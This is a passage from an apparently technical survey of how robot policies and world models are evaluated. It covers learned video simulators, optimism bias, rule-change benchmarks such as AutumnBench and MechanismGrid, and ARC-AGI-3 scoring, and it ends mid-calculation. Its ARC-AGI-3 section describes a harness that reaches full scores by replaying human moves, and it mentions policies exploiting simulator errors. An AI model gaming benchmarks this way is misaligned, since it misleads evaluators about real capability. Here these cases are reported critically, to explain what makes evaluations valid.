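| Diffusion Policy | 31/60 | 13/60 | 13–34% |

ThinkWorld's lead in unfamiliar settings is too large to attribute to chance in the trials, but the order of MolmoAct2 and LaWAM could easily change if the trials were repeated. In the cup task, MolmoAct2 succeeded in 11 of 15 trials in familiar settings and 14 of 15 in unfamiliar ones, but the intervals for those success rates (48–89% and 70–99%) overlap widely.

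Even the intervals for 60 trials are probably too narrow, because they treat the trials as independent. The 60 unfamiliar trials came from only 12 settings, and five attempts with the same objects tend to succeed or fail together. ThinkWorld's six failures in colour matching could all have occurred in two settings or been spread over six. More trials in the same settings would not show how the robot copes with others, so an evaluator interested in new conditions should usually add settings first. Kim and colleagues also trained only one version of ThinkWorld, so their results don't measure chance differences between training runs.

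ThinkWorld scored 87% in unfamiliar real settings, but on LIBERO-PRO it succeeded in 18.2% of attempts with changed positions and 31.9% with changed tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that the demonstrations for each real task covered at least six arrangements of the objects, so the policy was trained to adapt its movement to the scene.

### Partial credit and blind comparison

Partial credit gives more information about each trial. It distinguishes a robot that moved three dishes from one that moved none, even though both failed to clear them all. But different behaviour can get the same score. Under the rubric for π0.5, a robot gets four of eight points if it puts two of four dishes in the sink and ignores the others, or if it lifts all four and drops them on the floor. A robot that puts three in the sink and drops the fourth scores 88% without completing the task.

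The points within a trial also depend on one another, since a robot cannot put an item in a drawer it has failed to open. A confidence interval for ten trials with eight points each should therefore use a sample size of ten, not eighty. Reporting the rate of complete success beside the partial score would avoid most of these misunderstandings.

Awarding some points requires judgement, such as deciding whether a blanket lies "very neatly". An evaluator who knows which policy is running may score it more generously, set up the objects more favourably or wait a little longer before stopping a trial. In a *blind* comparison, a program chooses the policy at random and reveals its name only after the evaluator has recorded the score. Someone else can also score videos of the trials without knowing the policy, but this does not correct for a biased setup.

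Black and colleagues alternated between policies during their tests so that changes in lighting or wear on the robot would affect each policy about equally. They also removed trials that they had cancelled because of robot failures, lack of time or other causes. Decisions to cancel or remove a trial are safest when the person making them does not know which policy is running, and alternating between policies does not by itself hide this.

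Comparing two policies carefully takes a lot of robot time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 80% and 90%, evaluators need about 200 independent trials of each policy. At two to five minutes per trial, those 400 trials take 13 to 33 hours, not counting the time to reset the scene between them. This is one reason some researchers now replace part of the real testing with video predicted by a world model.

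## Using a learned simulator to test robots in unseen conditions

In a learned simulator, a policy sends its movement commands to a video world model instead of a robot, and the model generates the images that the robot's cameras would have recorded. Evaluators don't have to reset a table between trials, and they can add a new object by editing an image.

The simulator is also a learned model, so it can make errors in unseen conditions too. If the evaluators add an unfamiliar object, the world model has to predict how the object moves when the gripper touches it, and its training data may not cover that. A failed grasp in the video could then come from an error in the policy or in the simulator, and a grasp that succeeds in the video might fail on a real robot.

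### A trial inside generated video

At Google DeepMind, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested policies for a two-armed robot in this way. They fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings so that it would respond to the robot's movements. A trial goes as follows:

1. The simulator starts with one image from each of the robot's four cameras, tiled into a single picture.
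2. The policy receives these images and an instruction, and outputs the next second of movement.
3. The simulator takes the picture and the planned positions of the arms, and generates the next frames for all four cameras.
4. The policy receives the newest generated images and chooses its next movement. This repeats until the video is eight seconds long.
5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

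To create an unfamiliar scene, the researchers give the overhead image to an image editor, Google's Nano Banana, and describe a change, such as adding a pink brush. A second fine-tuned version of Veo 2 then generates matching images for the other three cameras. If the robot is supposed to move the brush, they also change its instruction.

### Checking the predictions with real robots

Choromanski and colleagues first compared eight versions of a policy on 80 familiar combinations of scene and instruction. They then tested five versions under four kinds of change:

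- a red, green or blue cloth on the table;
- a small soft toy, 8 to 10 centimetres long, as a distraction;
- a large soft toy, 25 to 30 centimetres long;
- a new object to handle, such as a teacup or a toy jeep.

They rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could. In all, they ran more than 1,600 real trials.

In familiar conditions, the simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, although its success rates were lower than the real ones. For the best policy, it predicted that adding toys would lower the success rate least, adding the cloth more and using a new object most, and the real trials showed the same order. The predicted and real success rates under the different changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect rising straight line. That is modest evidence by itself, because four unrelated pairs of numbers would correlate at least this strongly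 about 7% of the time. The simulator also predicted how the five policies compared with one another when the cloth or the toys were added. With new objects, all five did so badly that it was hard to tell them apart.

The cloth and the toys require little physics simulation, since nothing has to happen to them. A new object that the robot must pick up is a much harder test, but the low success rates in that case provide little evidence about the simulator's accuracy. Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that contact, especially with small objects, remains a problem. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The new objects were also unseen only by the policies, as Veo's general training videos may well have included teacups and toy cars.

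The videos can still suggest why a policy fails. When told to move the pink brush, the policy often approached a more familiar object, such as a banana. The researchers also simulated scenes that would be dangerous to set up. When asked to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When asked to close a laptop, it did so even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. The real robot did the same when the researchers recreated these scenes with props.

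### The right order and the wrong success rates

A simulator can rank policies correctly while getting their success rates wrong, and the reverse is also possible. Here is an invented example with three policies:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 76% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Simulator 1 underestimates every policy's success rate by 30 points but ranks the policies correctly. Simulator 2 is off by only 4 points on average but wrongly ranks B above A. Simulator 1 is therefore better for choosing between the policies, but it is unsuitable for checking whether a robot succeeds at least 70% of the time, because its low estimates would lead someone to reject all three.

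Choromanski and colleagues measured ranking errors by the *mean maximum rank violation*:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,|R_i-R_j|\,v_{ij}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator ranks policies $i$ and $j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each policy contributes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy the simulator misordered it with. Simulator 1 scores 0. Simulator 2 scores $(0.1+0.1+0)/3=0.067$, which is small because A and B have similar real success rates. Simulator 2's Pearson correlation of 0.96 would not reveal that it ranks the wrong policy first.

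*PrimeSim* (2026) tested learned simulators against the ordinary LIBERO simulator, which stood in for reality. The three best of eight policies succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of attempts in LIBERO. A fine-tuned version of the video generator Wan 2.2 underestimated these rates by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 percentage points respectively, so it ranked the best policy last of the three. Its rank correlation over all eight policies was still 0.90. The PrimeSim world model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points.

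Such figures also depend on which policies the evaluators choose. Policies with success rates ranging from 29% to 85%, as in that test, are easier to rank than policies that all succeed about 80% of the time. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits the simulator's errors.

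Some validations also do not require policies to respond to generated images. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the world model received the first image and each policy's sequence of actions. The paper reports a correlation of 0.983 between the world model's results and real success rates for six policies, over 90 matched sessions each.

### Generated success after a failed grasp

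Several studies have found that generated videos show robots succeeding too often. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this with WMBench, a benchmark containing 2,989 recordings of real robots doing eight tasks. About half come from human operators and half from policies, including failed attempts. The researchers also collected 324,000 generated video segments from more than 100 teams in a public competition and compared them with real executions. The segments make up roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete attempts, at 20 to 30 segments each.

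When policies acted inside the competition's models, the videos often showed higher success rates than the real robot achieved. The researchers' model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real rates, but they list optimistic predictions when contact should fail as an unsolved problem. Their out-of-distribution tests changed the colour of a container, the food in it and the surface of the table, and included both successful placements and spills. GigaWorld-1 handled the examples shown, but the researchers give no success rates for these tests, so the examples do not show how often it would fail.

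In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this tendency *optimism bias* and define it as the share of failing action sequences for which the model predicts success. They altered successful movements so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or opening the gripper too early. The bias was widespread among the 12 model configurations they tested. They attribute it to training data in which nearly every attempt succeeds. A model trained on such data can predict that a cup will be lifted regardless of the grip, much as the models in the AnyGoal tests could ignore the supplied action.

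Training on failures reduces false predictions of success, but it can increase false predictions of failure. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful demonstrations, executed them to see which ones failed, and added the results to the training data of a model that estimates whether an action sequence will succeed. On 484 failures from LIBERO's Goal suite, a model trained on the usual data predicted success in 80% of cases, while four models trained with the added data did so in 30% to 43%. The paper gives full results for one of the four, and in that model the share of successful attempts wrongly predicted to fail rose from 31% to 38%. On LIBERO's suite of long tasks, the same model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successes, so the first figure alone would be misleading.

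The low success rates in the Veo study seem to contradict these results. One possible explanation is that the direction of the error depends on how good the policy is. *ProWorld* (2026) compared generated and real success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task, and the best-fitting line was

$$s_{\text{sim}}=0.82\,s_{\text{real}}+10.5.$$

On this line, a policy with a real success rate of 10% appears to succeed 19% of the time, and one with a real rate of 90% appears to succeed 84% of the time. False successes raise the score of a policy that usually fails, and garbled videos of good grasps lower the score of one that usually succeeds.

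The person or model judging the video can add further errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes cases in which the vision-language model GPT-4o scored videos as successes or near-successes even though the scene had hardly changed.

### Simulators that understate the gap

A simulator can underestimate success rates by 30 points in both the familiar and the changed scene and still give the correct absolute drop between them. If it overestimates success only in the changed scene, the generalisation gap looks smaller than it is.

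In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven world models, using the RoboTwin simulator as the reference. They moved, turned or resized an object in small steps and looked for neighbouring settings where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They selected 60 such pairs and remeasured the reference success rates with new random seeds, so that a lucky first measurement would not exaggerate the difference. They then ran each policy ten times in each setting inside each world model.

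In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95%), the world model understated the change in success rate. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. With ties counted as errors, the best model for each kind of change identified the less reliable setting in only 69% of pairs for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. Repeating the reference test identified it correctly in at least 95% of pairs.

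These results are much worse than those of the Veo study, but the tests differ. Choromanski and colleagues averaged over several scenes for each kind of change, whereas Zhang, Tang and colleagues chose cases where a small difference decides the outcome. A simulator may therefore be accurate enough to show that new objects are harder for a robot than new tablecloths, but not to show at what angle the robot can no longer grasp a bottle.

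### Is a better-looking simulator more useful?

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *World-in-World*, tested world models by how much they help an agent choose its actions. In one task, the agent uses the generated videos to plan its way through a scanned building and identify a partly hidden object. Visual quality was a poor guide to success, which was more closely related to how well the predicted views matched what the agent would really see after its actions.

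Without a world model, the success rate was 50.3%. Using the generator Wan 2.1 raised it to 58.3%, and training Wan 2.1 on actions recorded in other buildings raised it to 62.6%. The commercial generator Runway Gen4 gave the highest rate, 64.8%, without such training, so a world model does not need it to be useful.

The gains were less consistent when a robot arm had to move objects. With one starting policy, the best world model raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%, only four more successes in 200 attempts. With a weaker starting policy, it raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%. The researchers also observed that video generators may reproduce patterns from their training videos or fail to follow the requested action in unfamiliar surroundings.

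Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.78 between measures of visual fidelity and the usefulness of a simulator. Part of this correlation comes from their scoring, which gave 3 points for the right outcome in a good video, 2 for the right outcome in a flawed video, 1 for the wrong outcome in a good video and 0 for the wrong outcome in a flawed one. Better-looking videos therefore get higher scores even when the predicted outcome is the same. Visual measures can also mislead. Models with steadier backgrounds tended to score worse, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background.

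### Training in imagined scenes

Researchers can also train a policy in a learned simulator and then test it on a real robot. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a version of OpenVLA-OFT inside a video world model. For each starting image and instruction, the policy made eight attempts, GPT-4o judged which ones succeeded, and training made the actions from the successful attempts more likely.

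The researchers then tested it on a real robot with four tasks that were not part of this practice. They compared it with the original policy, which had learned only from demonstrations, and with one that had practised in SIMPLER, an ordinary physics simulator. Each policy had 50 attempts per task.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
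| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The large gains with the eggplant are good evidence that the policy learned more than how to exploit the world model's errors. The comparison with the policy trained in SIMPLER is less clear, because that policy had the advantage of practising on digital copies of the test scenes but also had a different reward, which gave points for partial progress.

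Sharma and colleagues also edited distracting objects into the starting images. Practice with these images raised the success rate on the ordinary tasks from 74% to 78%, but the difference is within the margin of error, and they measured it only inside the world model. The result is therefore not evidence that this practice prepares a robot for real clutter.

In a more direct test, the researchers gave the world model the first camera image of each real test scene and let the policy practise from there, without moving the robot. The policy's real-world success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but its performance on the other tasks generally got worse. Sharma and colleagues note that the method fails when the first image is too different from the world model's training data. The robot then has to collect recordings in the new scene first. After the researchers updated the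 world model with about 100 real attempts at each of the four tasks, further practice in it raised the success rate at closing the drawer to 95%.

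## When the rules change: AutumnBench and MechanismGrid

An unfamiliar object or room appears in a robot's camera images, so the robot gets at least some sign that conditions are new. A change in the rules may give no sign, as when oil on a table does not show on camera.

A world model that predicts from the current image and action alone must then fail, because the same input now has a different correct answer. Suppose the command "up" moves an agent up, right, down or left, depending on a hidden setting, and all four settings are equally common. A fixed prediction is right at most a quarter of the time, however large the model and its training set. To do better, a system has to learn the current rules from the results of recent actions and notice when those results are out of date.

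### Exploring without a goal

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose a test procedure called WorldTest:

1. The evaluators tell the agent what kind of task it will face, but give no details.
2. The agent explores an environment without a goal or reward. It can return the environment to its starting state at any time, and it decides when to stop exploring.
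3. The evaluators hide part of the picture, set a goal or change a rule. They score only what the agent does in this modified environment.

AutumnBench applies the procedure to 43 small worlds made of coloured cells, on grids from 3×3 to 25×25. The agent can press one of four arrow keys, click on a cell or wait. Some worlds resemble board games and others resemble physical processes such as plant growth. Seventeen of the worlds involve chance.

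In one example, the agent searches a 5×5 grid for hidden treasure. The arrow keys move a grey probe, and a blue bar along the top shows the probe's distance from the nearest treasure, with a small random error. Clicking on a hidden treasure reveals it.

Each world comes with three tasks:

- In *masked-frame prediction*, the agent steps through a recording in which part of the grid is hidden towards the end. It then picks the correct contents of the hidden part from six options.
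- In *change detection*, the world starts out normal and one of its rules changes at some point. The agent has to say at which step this happened.
- In *planning*, the agent has to make part of the grid match a given picture.

Only change detection involves a new rule. The other two tasks test whether the agent can use the rules it discovered while exploring.

The first two tasks differ in how they treat partial success. Masked-frame prediction, like planning, is scored as right or wrong, while change detection gives credit for a late answer. The correct answer, $t^*$, is the first step at which the agent sees something that the original rules made impossible. When the treasure probe is next to a visible treasure, for example, the bar can be up to three cells long. A bar of three cells therefore proves nothing, but a bar of five cells means that a rule has changed. An agent that names step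 $t$ scores

$$\text{score}(t)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t<t^*-1,\\ 1 & \text{if } t=t^*-1 \text{ or } t=t^*,\\ 1.377\,f(t)-1.178 & \text{if } t>t^*,\end{cases}\qquad f(t)=\frac{1}{1-\frac{t}{t^*}e^{-t/t^*}}.$$

The score depends only on the ratio between the step the agent names and the step at which the rule changes, so the same delay lowers the score less when the change comes later. An agent that names step 20 for a change at step 10 scores 0.71, while one that names step 110 for a change at step 100 loses less than 0.01. Even an extremely late answer scores about 0.2.

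### People and models on AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. The table shows the models' scores and what an agent scores by guessing or by acting at random for up to 1,000 steps.

| Agent | Masked frame | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
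| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Random | 16.7% | – | 39.9% |

Over all three tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%, o3 scored 27.5% and people scored 90.2%. People did better than the models on each task. In 12 of the 43 worlds, no model scored above zero on any task. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores do not show what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

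Each model attempted each problem once. With 43 problems per task, the margin of error is around 14 percentage points, so most of the differences among the 2025 models could be due to chance.

All five 2025 models did worse at planning than an agent that pressed keys at random. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models probably took far fewer steps, but many of the goals are evidently easy to reach by accident. Random actions also triggered the rule change within 1,000 steps in 80% of cases on average. An agent that acted at random for 1,000 steps and then gave the last step as its answer would score at least 16% on change detection, which is higher than the scores of three of the models.

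The human score of 90.2% is based on the 80th percentile of about 20 people's scores on each problem, not their average. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure because some online participants made little effort. On a problem scored as right or wrong, five successes out of 20 are enough for full marks. Even if all 20 people guessed at random in masked-frame prediction, they would get full marks on about 23% of the problems. A model given 20 attempts and scored in the same way would also do better than it did with one. People may still be far ahead, but the published gap overstates the difference between a typical person and a model.

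### Resets, waiting and stubborn beliefs

Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to how people explore and how they revise their beliefs. People often seemed to use resets as experiments, returning to the start and repeating nearly the same actions with one detail changed. To measure this, the researchers compared the actions just before each reset with those just after it. On average, the longest sequence shared by both made up 64% of the actions for people and 19% to 36% for the models.

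While exploring, people also triggered an average of 92.5% of each world's rules, compared with 69% to 83% for the 2025 models. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more of the rules. This does not prove that better exploration would have raised the scores, because a simple world is easier both to explore and to solve.

Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from one world show both problems. The world contained a single blue cell that moves by itself. The model pressed arrow keys, watched the cell move, and concluded that "left" moves it right and the other three keys move it left. According to its notes, it never tried waiting, which would have shown that the cell moves without any key press. During the test, the cell moved up and down without any key presses. The model wrote that this differed from what it had seen before, but then looked for a pattern in the movements instead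 of revisiting its conclusion that the keys moved the cell.

The input format may also have held the models back. People watched a moving picture, while the models received each grid as a list of colour names. Warrier and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt on 24 of the problems, and most differences were below ten percentage points. They did not test the models with pictures.

A program with direct access to the true rules also did worse than the human aggregate on all three tasks, so knowing the rules is not enough by itself. In planning, for example, the program searched no more than ten moves ahead.

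### Learning a rule from 256 moves

An AutumnBench agent has to gather its own evidence, so a low score may reflect poor exploration or poor use of what it found. In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) ruled out poor exploration by supplying the evidence. They trained small visual world models and tested whether the models could infer unfamiliar rules from recorded moves.

Their main environment, MechanismGrid, is a 17×17 grid with obstacles. The commands are up, down, left, right and wait. The models trained on nine rules, one at a time:

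- the agent moves one cell in the direction of the command;
- the command is rotated clockwise by 90, 180 or 270 degrees (three rules);
- left and right are swapped;
- a wind pushes the agent south;
- a wind pushes it south on one side of the grid and north on the other;
- the agent bounces off walls;
- gates on even-numbered rows block sideways movement.

The tests used ten pairs of these rules that never occurred together in training. For instance, with a 90-degree rotation and a south wind, the command "up" moves the agent one cell right and the wind pushes it one cell down, so it moves diagonally. As in AnyGoal, the tests combine familiar parts in new ways, but here the parts are rules instead of states and actions.

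A prediction works as follows:

1. The evaluators take random actions under the test rules and record up to 256 *transitions*. Each consists of the image before an action, the action and the image after it.
2. The model converts each transition into a list of numbers.
3. Given a new image and action, the model picks out the relevant transitions and uses them to predict a compressed description of the next image.

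In training, the model practises this under many different rules, so it learns to use a set of transitions. Its weights are frozen during the test, and only the transitions it receives are new. To score a prediction, a program compares it with the descriptions of all possible next positions and checks whether the closest description is the correct one.

A model might also improve with more training simply because it gets better at guessing without evidence. Yan and colleagues therefore measure the *context benefit*,

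$$G(C,K)=v_K-v_0,$$

where $v_K$ is the accuracy with $K$ transitions and $v_0$ the accuracy with none, both for a model trained with an amount of computation $C$. For prediction errors, they use the percentage reduction, $100(1-v_K/v_0)$.

With the least training, the MechanismGrid model was right 30.5% of the time whether it received 256 transitions in its context or none. With the most training, which took about 5,000 times as much computation, it was right 34.6% of the time without transitions and 69.1% with them, a gain of 34.5 percentage points.

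In a second environment, KeyDoor, the agent must also collect a key to open a door. The benefit there grew by 75.7 points as computation increased 800-fold. The KeyDoor models had already been trained on some combinations of rules, which may have made new combinations easier.

Kang and colleagues had found that more training clips did not help video models predict unfamiliar speeds. Yan and colleagues' models had an advantage because they received evidence about the new conditions during the test. These models are also tiny, with at most 790,000 parameters, and the main results come from one training run at each amount of computation.

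The method was less successful when a rule's strength lay outside the training range. In PointMass, the agent pushes a weight, and the same command can produce a weaker or stronger force. The models trained on forces two and three times the normal strength, in either direction, and the tests used four times. With 256 transitions, accuracy at picking the correct next image from 64 rose from 11.7% to 32.9%, which was well above chance but far from reliable.

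An average can also hide a complete failure to learn a rule. In a separate experiment, the researchers withheld even-row gates from training but included gates on odd rows and on columns. With 256 transitions, overall accuracy under the new rule rose from 66.8% to 87.3%. But in the cases where a gate should have stopped the agent, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 0.4%, because the models almost always predicted that the agent would pass through.

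### Breaking the link between action and outcome

The recorded images might help for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as showing the model what the grid looks like. To check this, Yan and colleagues altered only the transitions. The table shows the results for the unseen pairs in MechanismGrid. "Navigation" is the share of attempts in which a planner using the model reached its goal.

| Transitions supplied | Accuracy | Navigation |
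|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Correct rules, same layout | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Correct rules, different layout | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rules, same layout | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Actions moved to other transitions | 40.2% | 7.4% |
| Outcomes moved to other transitions | 29.2% | 6.5% |
| One transition repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| Correct transitions in reverse order | 69.1% | 42.3% |

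Transitions from a different layout improved accuracy as much as transitions from the same layout, so the benefit did not depend on familiar scenery. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers paired each action with the wrong images. Accuracy stayed somewhat higher when only the actions were wrong, possibly because the images still showed what kinds of movement occur. Reversing the order could not have affected accuracy, because the model receives no information about order.

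Providing transitions from the wrong rules led to worse results than providing none. A robot that kept relying on its old experience after the rules changed would have the same problem.

### Better predictions and worse navigation

More training usually improved the predictions of Yan and colleagues' model, but it did not always help the planner reach its goal. The planner compares sequences of four moves with a separate network that estimates how far each predicted position is from the goal.

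This network was the main obstacle in KeyDoor. Replacing it with a program that looked up the true distance raised success with 256 transitions to nearly 100% for the models with more training. With the learned estimate, the context benefit in navigation grew by only 23.4 percentage points. The network receives descriptions of the predicted position and the goal, but not the transitions, so it cannot account for the current rules, which often affect the number of moves to a goal.

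In MechanismGrid, errors in the predictions were part of the problem. The benefit of context in navigation peaked at 45.9 points, then fell to 26.6 for the model with the most training. It also fell when the planner used true distances. Over the same range of training, the error in the predicted descriptions rose for unseen pairs of rules.

Yan and colleagues use the term *compositional overfitting* to describe what happens when a model keeps improving on the rules it was trained on but gets worse at combining them. In five of six training runs, error on unseen pairs of rules rose late in training while error on the familiar rules fell. In one run, error rose by 22% on the unseen pairs and fell by 27% on the familiar rules.

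Accuracy hardly changed during this time because a prediction counts as correct as long as the correct position is the closest match. A planner is more demanding because it feeds each predicted description back into the model to predict the next move, and small errors can build up. Even at 69% accuracy per move, a model would get four moves in a row right only about 23% of the time if its errors were independent.

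### A key that stops working

Yan and colleagues made sure the transitions came from the current rules. A system on its own would have to find out when its experience no longer applies. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, tested this with a language-model agent that keeps written rules about its environment.

Each rule has the form "if condition $C$ holds, action $A$ has result $Y$". The agent predicts the result of an action before taking it, and proposes new rules when the prediction is wrong. It can test these rules with experiments or wait for later events to confirm them. The agent can use a proposed rule in planning only after enough separate episodes, objects and tests support it. Counterexamples can narrow, suspend or remove a rule. The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, does not change.

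The tests took place in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. In each episode, the agent had to unlock a door with one of three keys and pick up a box in the next room. The blue key worked in the first 20 episodes and the green key in the next 20, but the agent was not told of the change. The red key matched the colour of the door but never worked.

Two versions added another unexpected rule. In one, the agent could lift the box only with the door shut and its hands empty. In the other, the key unlocked the door but did not open it, and the agent had to put the key down before opening the door. A third version served as an easier control. The table shows success rates before and after the switch, with 60 episodes in each half. WorldEvolver also updates its knowledge as it goes along, while the frozen model cannot store new rules.

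| Version | Frozen model | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box needs a shut door | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
| Door needs a second action | 2% → 0% | 7% → 17% | 78% → 82% |
| Control | 48% → 50% | 20% → 27% | 83% → 78% |

In runs that the researchers had not used during development, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of episodes and the frozen model solved 1.3%. When they also shuffled the names of the colours and rooms, EvoBelief solved 80.8% and the frozen model 7.1%, so EvoBelief did not rely on particular names.

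The designers chose rules that contradict what a language model would predict, and the frozen model was already failing before the keys changed. Its 1.3% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the switch, and the gap mostly measures the value of learning the first set of rules. EvoBelief's own success rate after episode 20 is the evidence that it can also adapt to a change. Earlier learning helped that rate, because the agent began with no rules but after the switch had to replace only the one about the key.

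Without experiments, the agent never found enough support for the important rules and did no better than the frozen model. EvoBelief received text descriptions of its surroundings, so the tests do not show whether the method would work from camera images.

### Noticing a change from falling scores

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on hidden rules for making decisions, using 256 problems from finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In an invented example, an agent sees details of a security alert and chooses whether to ignore it, monitor it, restrict the account or isolate the computer. The hidden rule might depend on the number of failed logins and the amount of data sent. The agent's choices do not affect later cases, so the setting is simpler than a grid world or a robot's workspace.

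The agent can invent cases and see how good each of the four actions would be. It then decides real cases in small batches and learns how well it did. At some point, one factor in the rule is replaced by another, and a third starts to count in the opposite direction. Nobody tells the agent about the change, so it has to infer it from worse results or new experiments.

The score, *calibrated accuracy*, averages zero for random choices and is 100% for perfect ones. *Change recognition* measures how well the agent identifies what changed. The table shows five of the eight models.

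| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Cases invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 5 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran the most experiments and, after the change, repeated the most earlier experiments. It still scored below two models that ran fewer, so the choice of experiments, or the conclusions drawn from them, must also have mattered.

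Wang, Lai and colleagues also ran the test with a fixed rule to measure how much the rule change lowered accuracy. Average accuracy was 6.2 percentage points higher with the fixed rule. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, while GPT-6 Sol hardly gained at all. When the rule did change, letting the models keep the details of past cases raised the average by 9.4 points. The eight models averaged only 37% in the standard test, so they fell well short of a perfect score even with a fixed rule, and most of their difficulty lay in working out the first rule.

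## Games with undisclosed rules: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 focuses on working out unfamiliar rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks, released this collection of 135 puzzle games in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing.

The best models scored below 1% at the time. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one *harness* (the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools) and 99.9% with another.

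### What the player sees

Each game takes place on a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player uses some combination of five keys, an undo and clicks on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols and tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. They built the new rules from ideas that nearly everyone has, such as symmetry, gravity and objects that bounce.

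The first level is easy and shows how the controls work, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers wanted random play to solve a level less than once in 10,000 attempts. After the first level, an agent is therefore unlikely to succeed by accident, unlike in AutumnBench's planning tasks, where it often could.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game once, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, though a typical person would not solve them all.

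### Why most of the games are hidden

A published game may not be new to a model. A developer may have trained the model on recordings of the game, or a programmer may have built the solution into the harness. To demonstrate the second problem, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

Less obvious help can also raise a score. Researchers built a harness using three of the games, and the foundation then tried it on others. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the original three, so the example suggests that such gains carry over unevenly to unseen games, although the foundation concludes that they do not carry over.

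The foundation published only 25 of the games. Another 55 form the *semi-private* set, which it uses to test commercial models. Each test sends the games to outside servers, where these models run. Developers agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that some of it may leak over time. The remaining 55 games are the *private* set, reserved for a competition.

According to the paper, the hidden games are much harder than the public ones, but the testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model tested in July, scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, which fits the paper's description.

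### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. To set the baseline for a level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they used, and takes the one in the middle. If the baseline for level $\ell$ is $h_\ell$ and the agent finishes in $a_\ell$ actions, the level score is

$$e_\ell=\min\left\{1.15,\left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right\}.$$

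An unfinished level scores zero. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it scores $(20/40)^2=0.25$. (The formula printed in the paper puts the cap inside the square, which would allow scores up to 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.)

The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. An agent finishes the first four in 10, 20, 25 and 40 actions and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 1.15, 1, 0.64, 0.25 and 0, so its game score is

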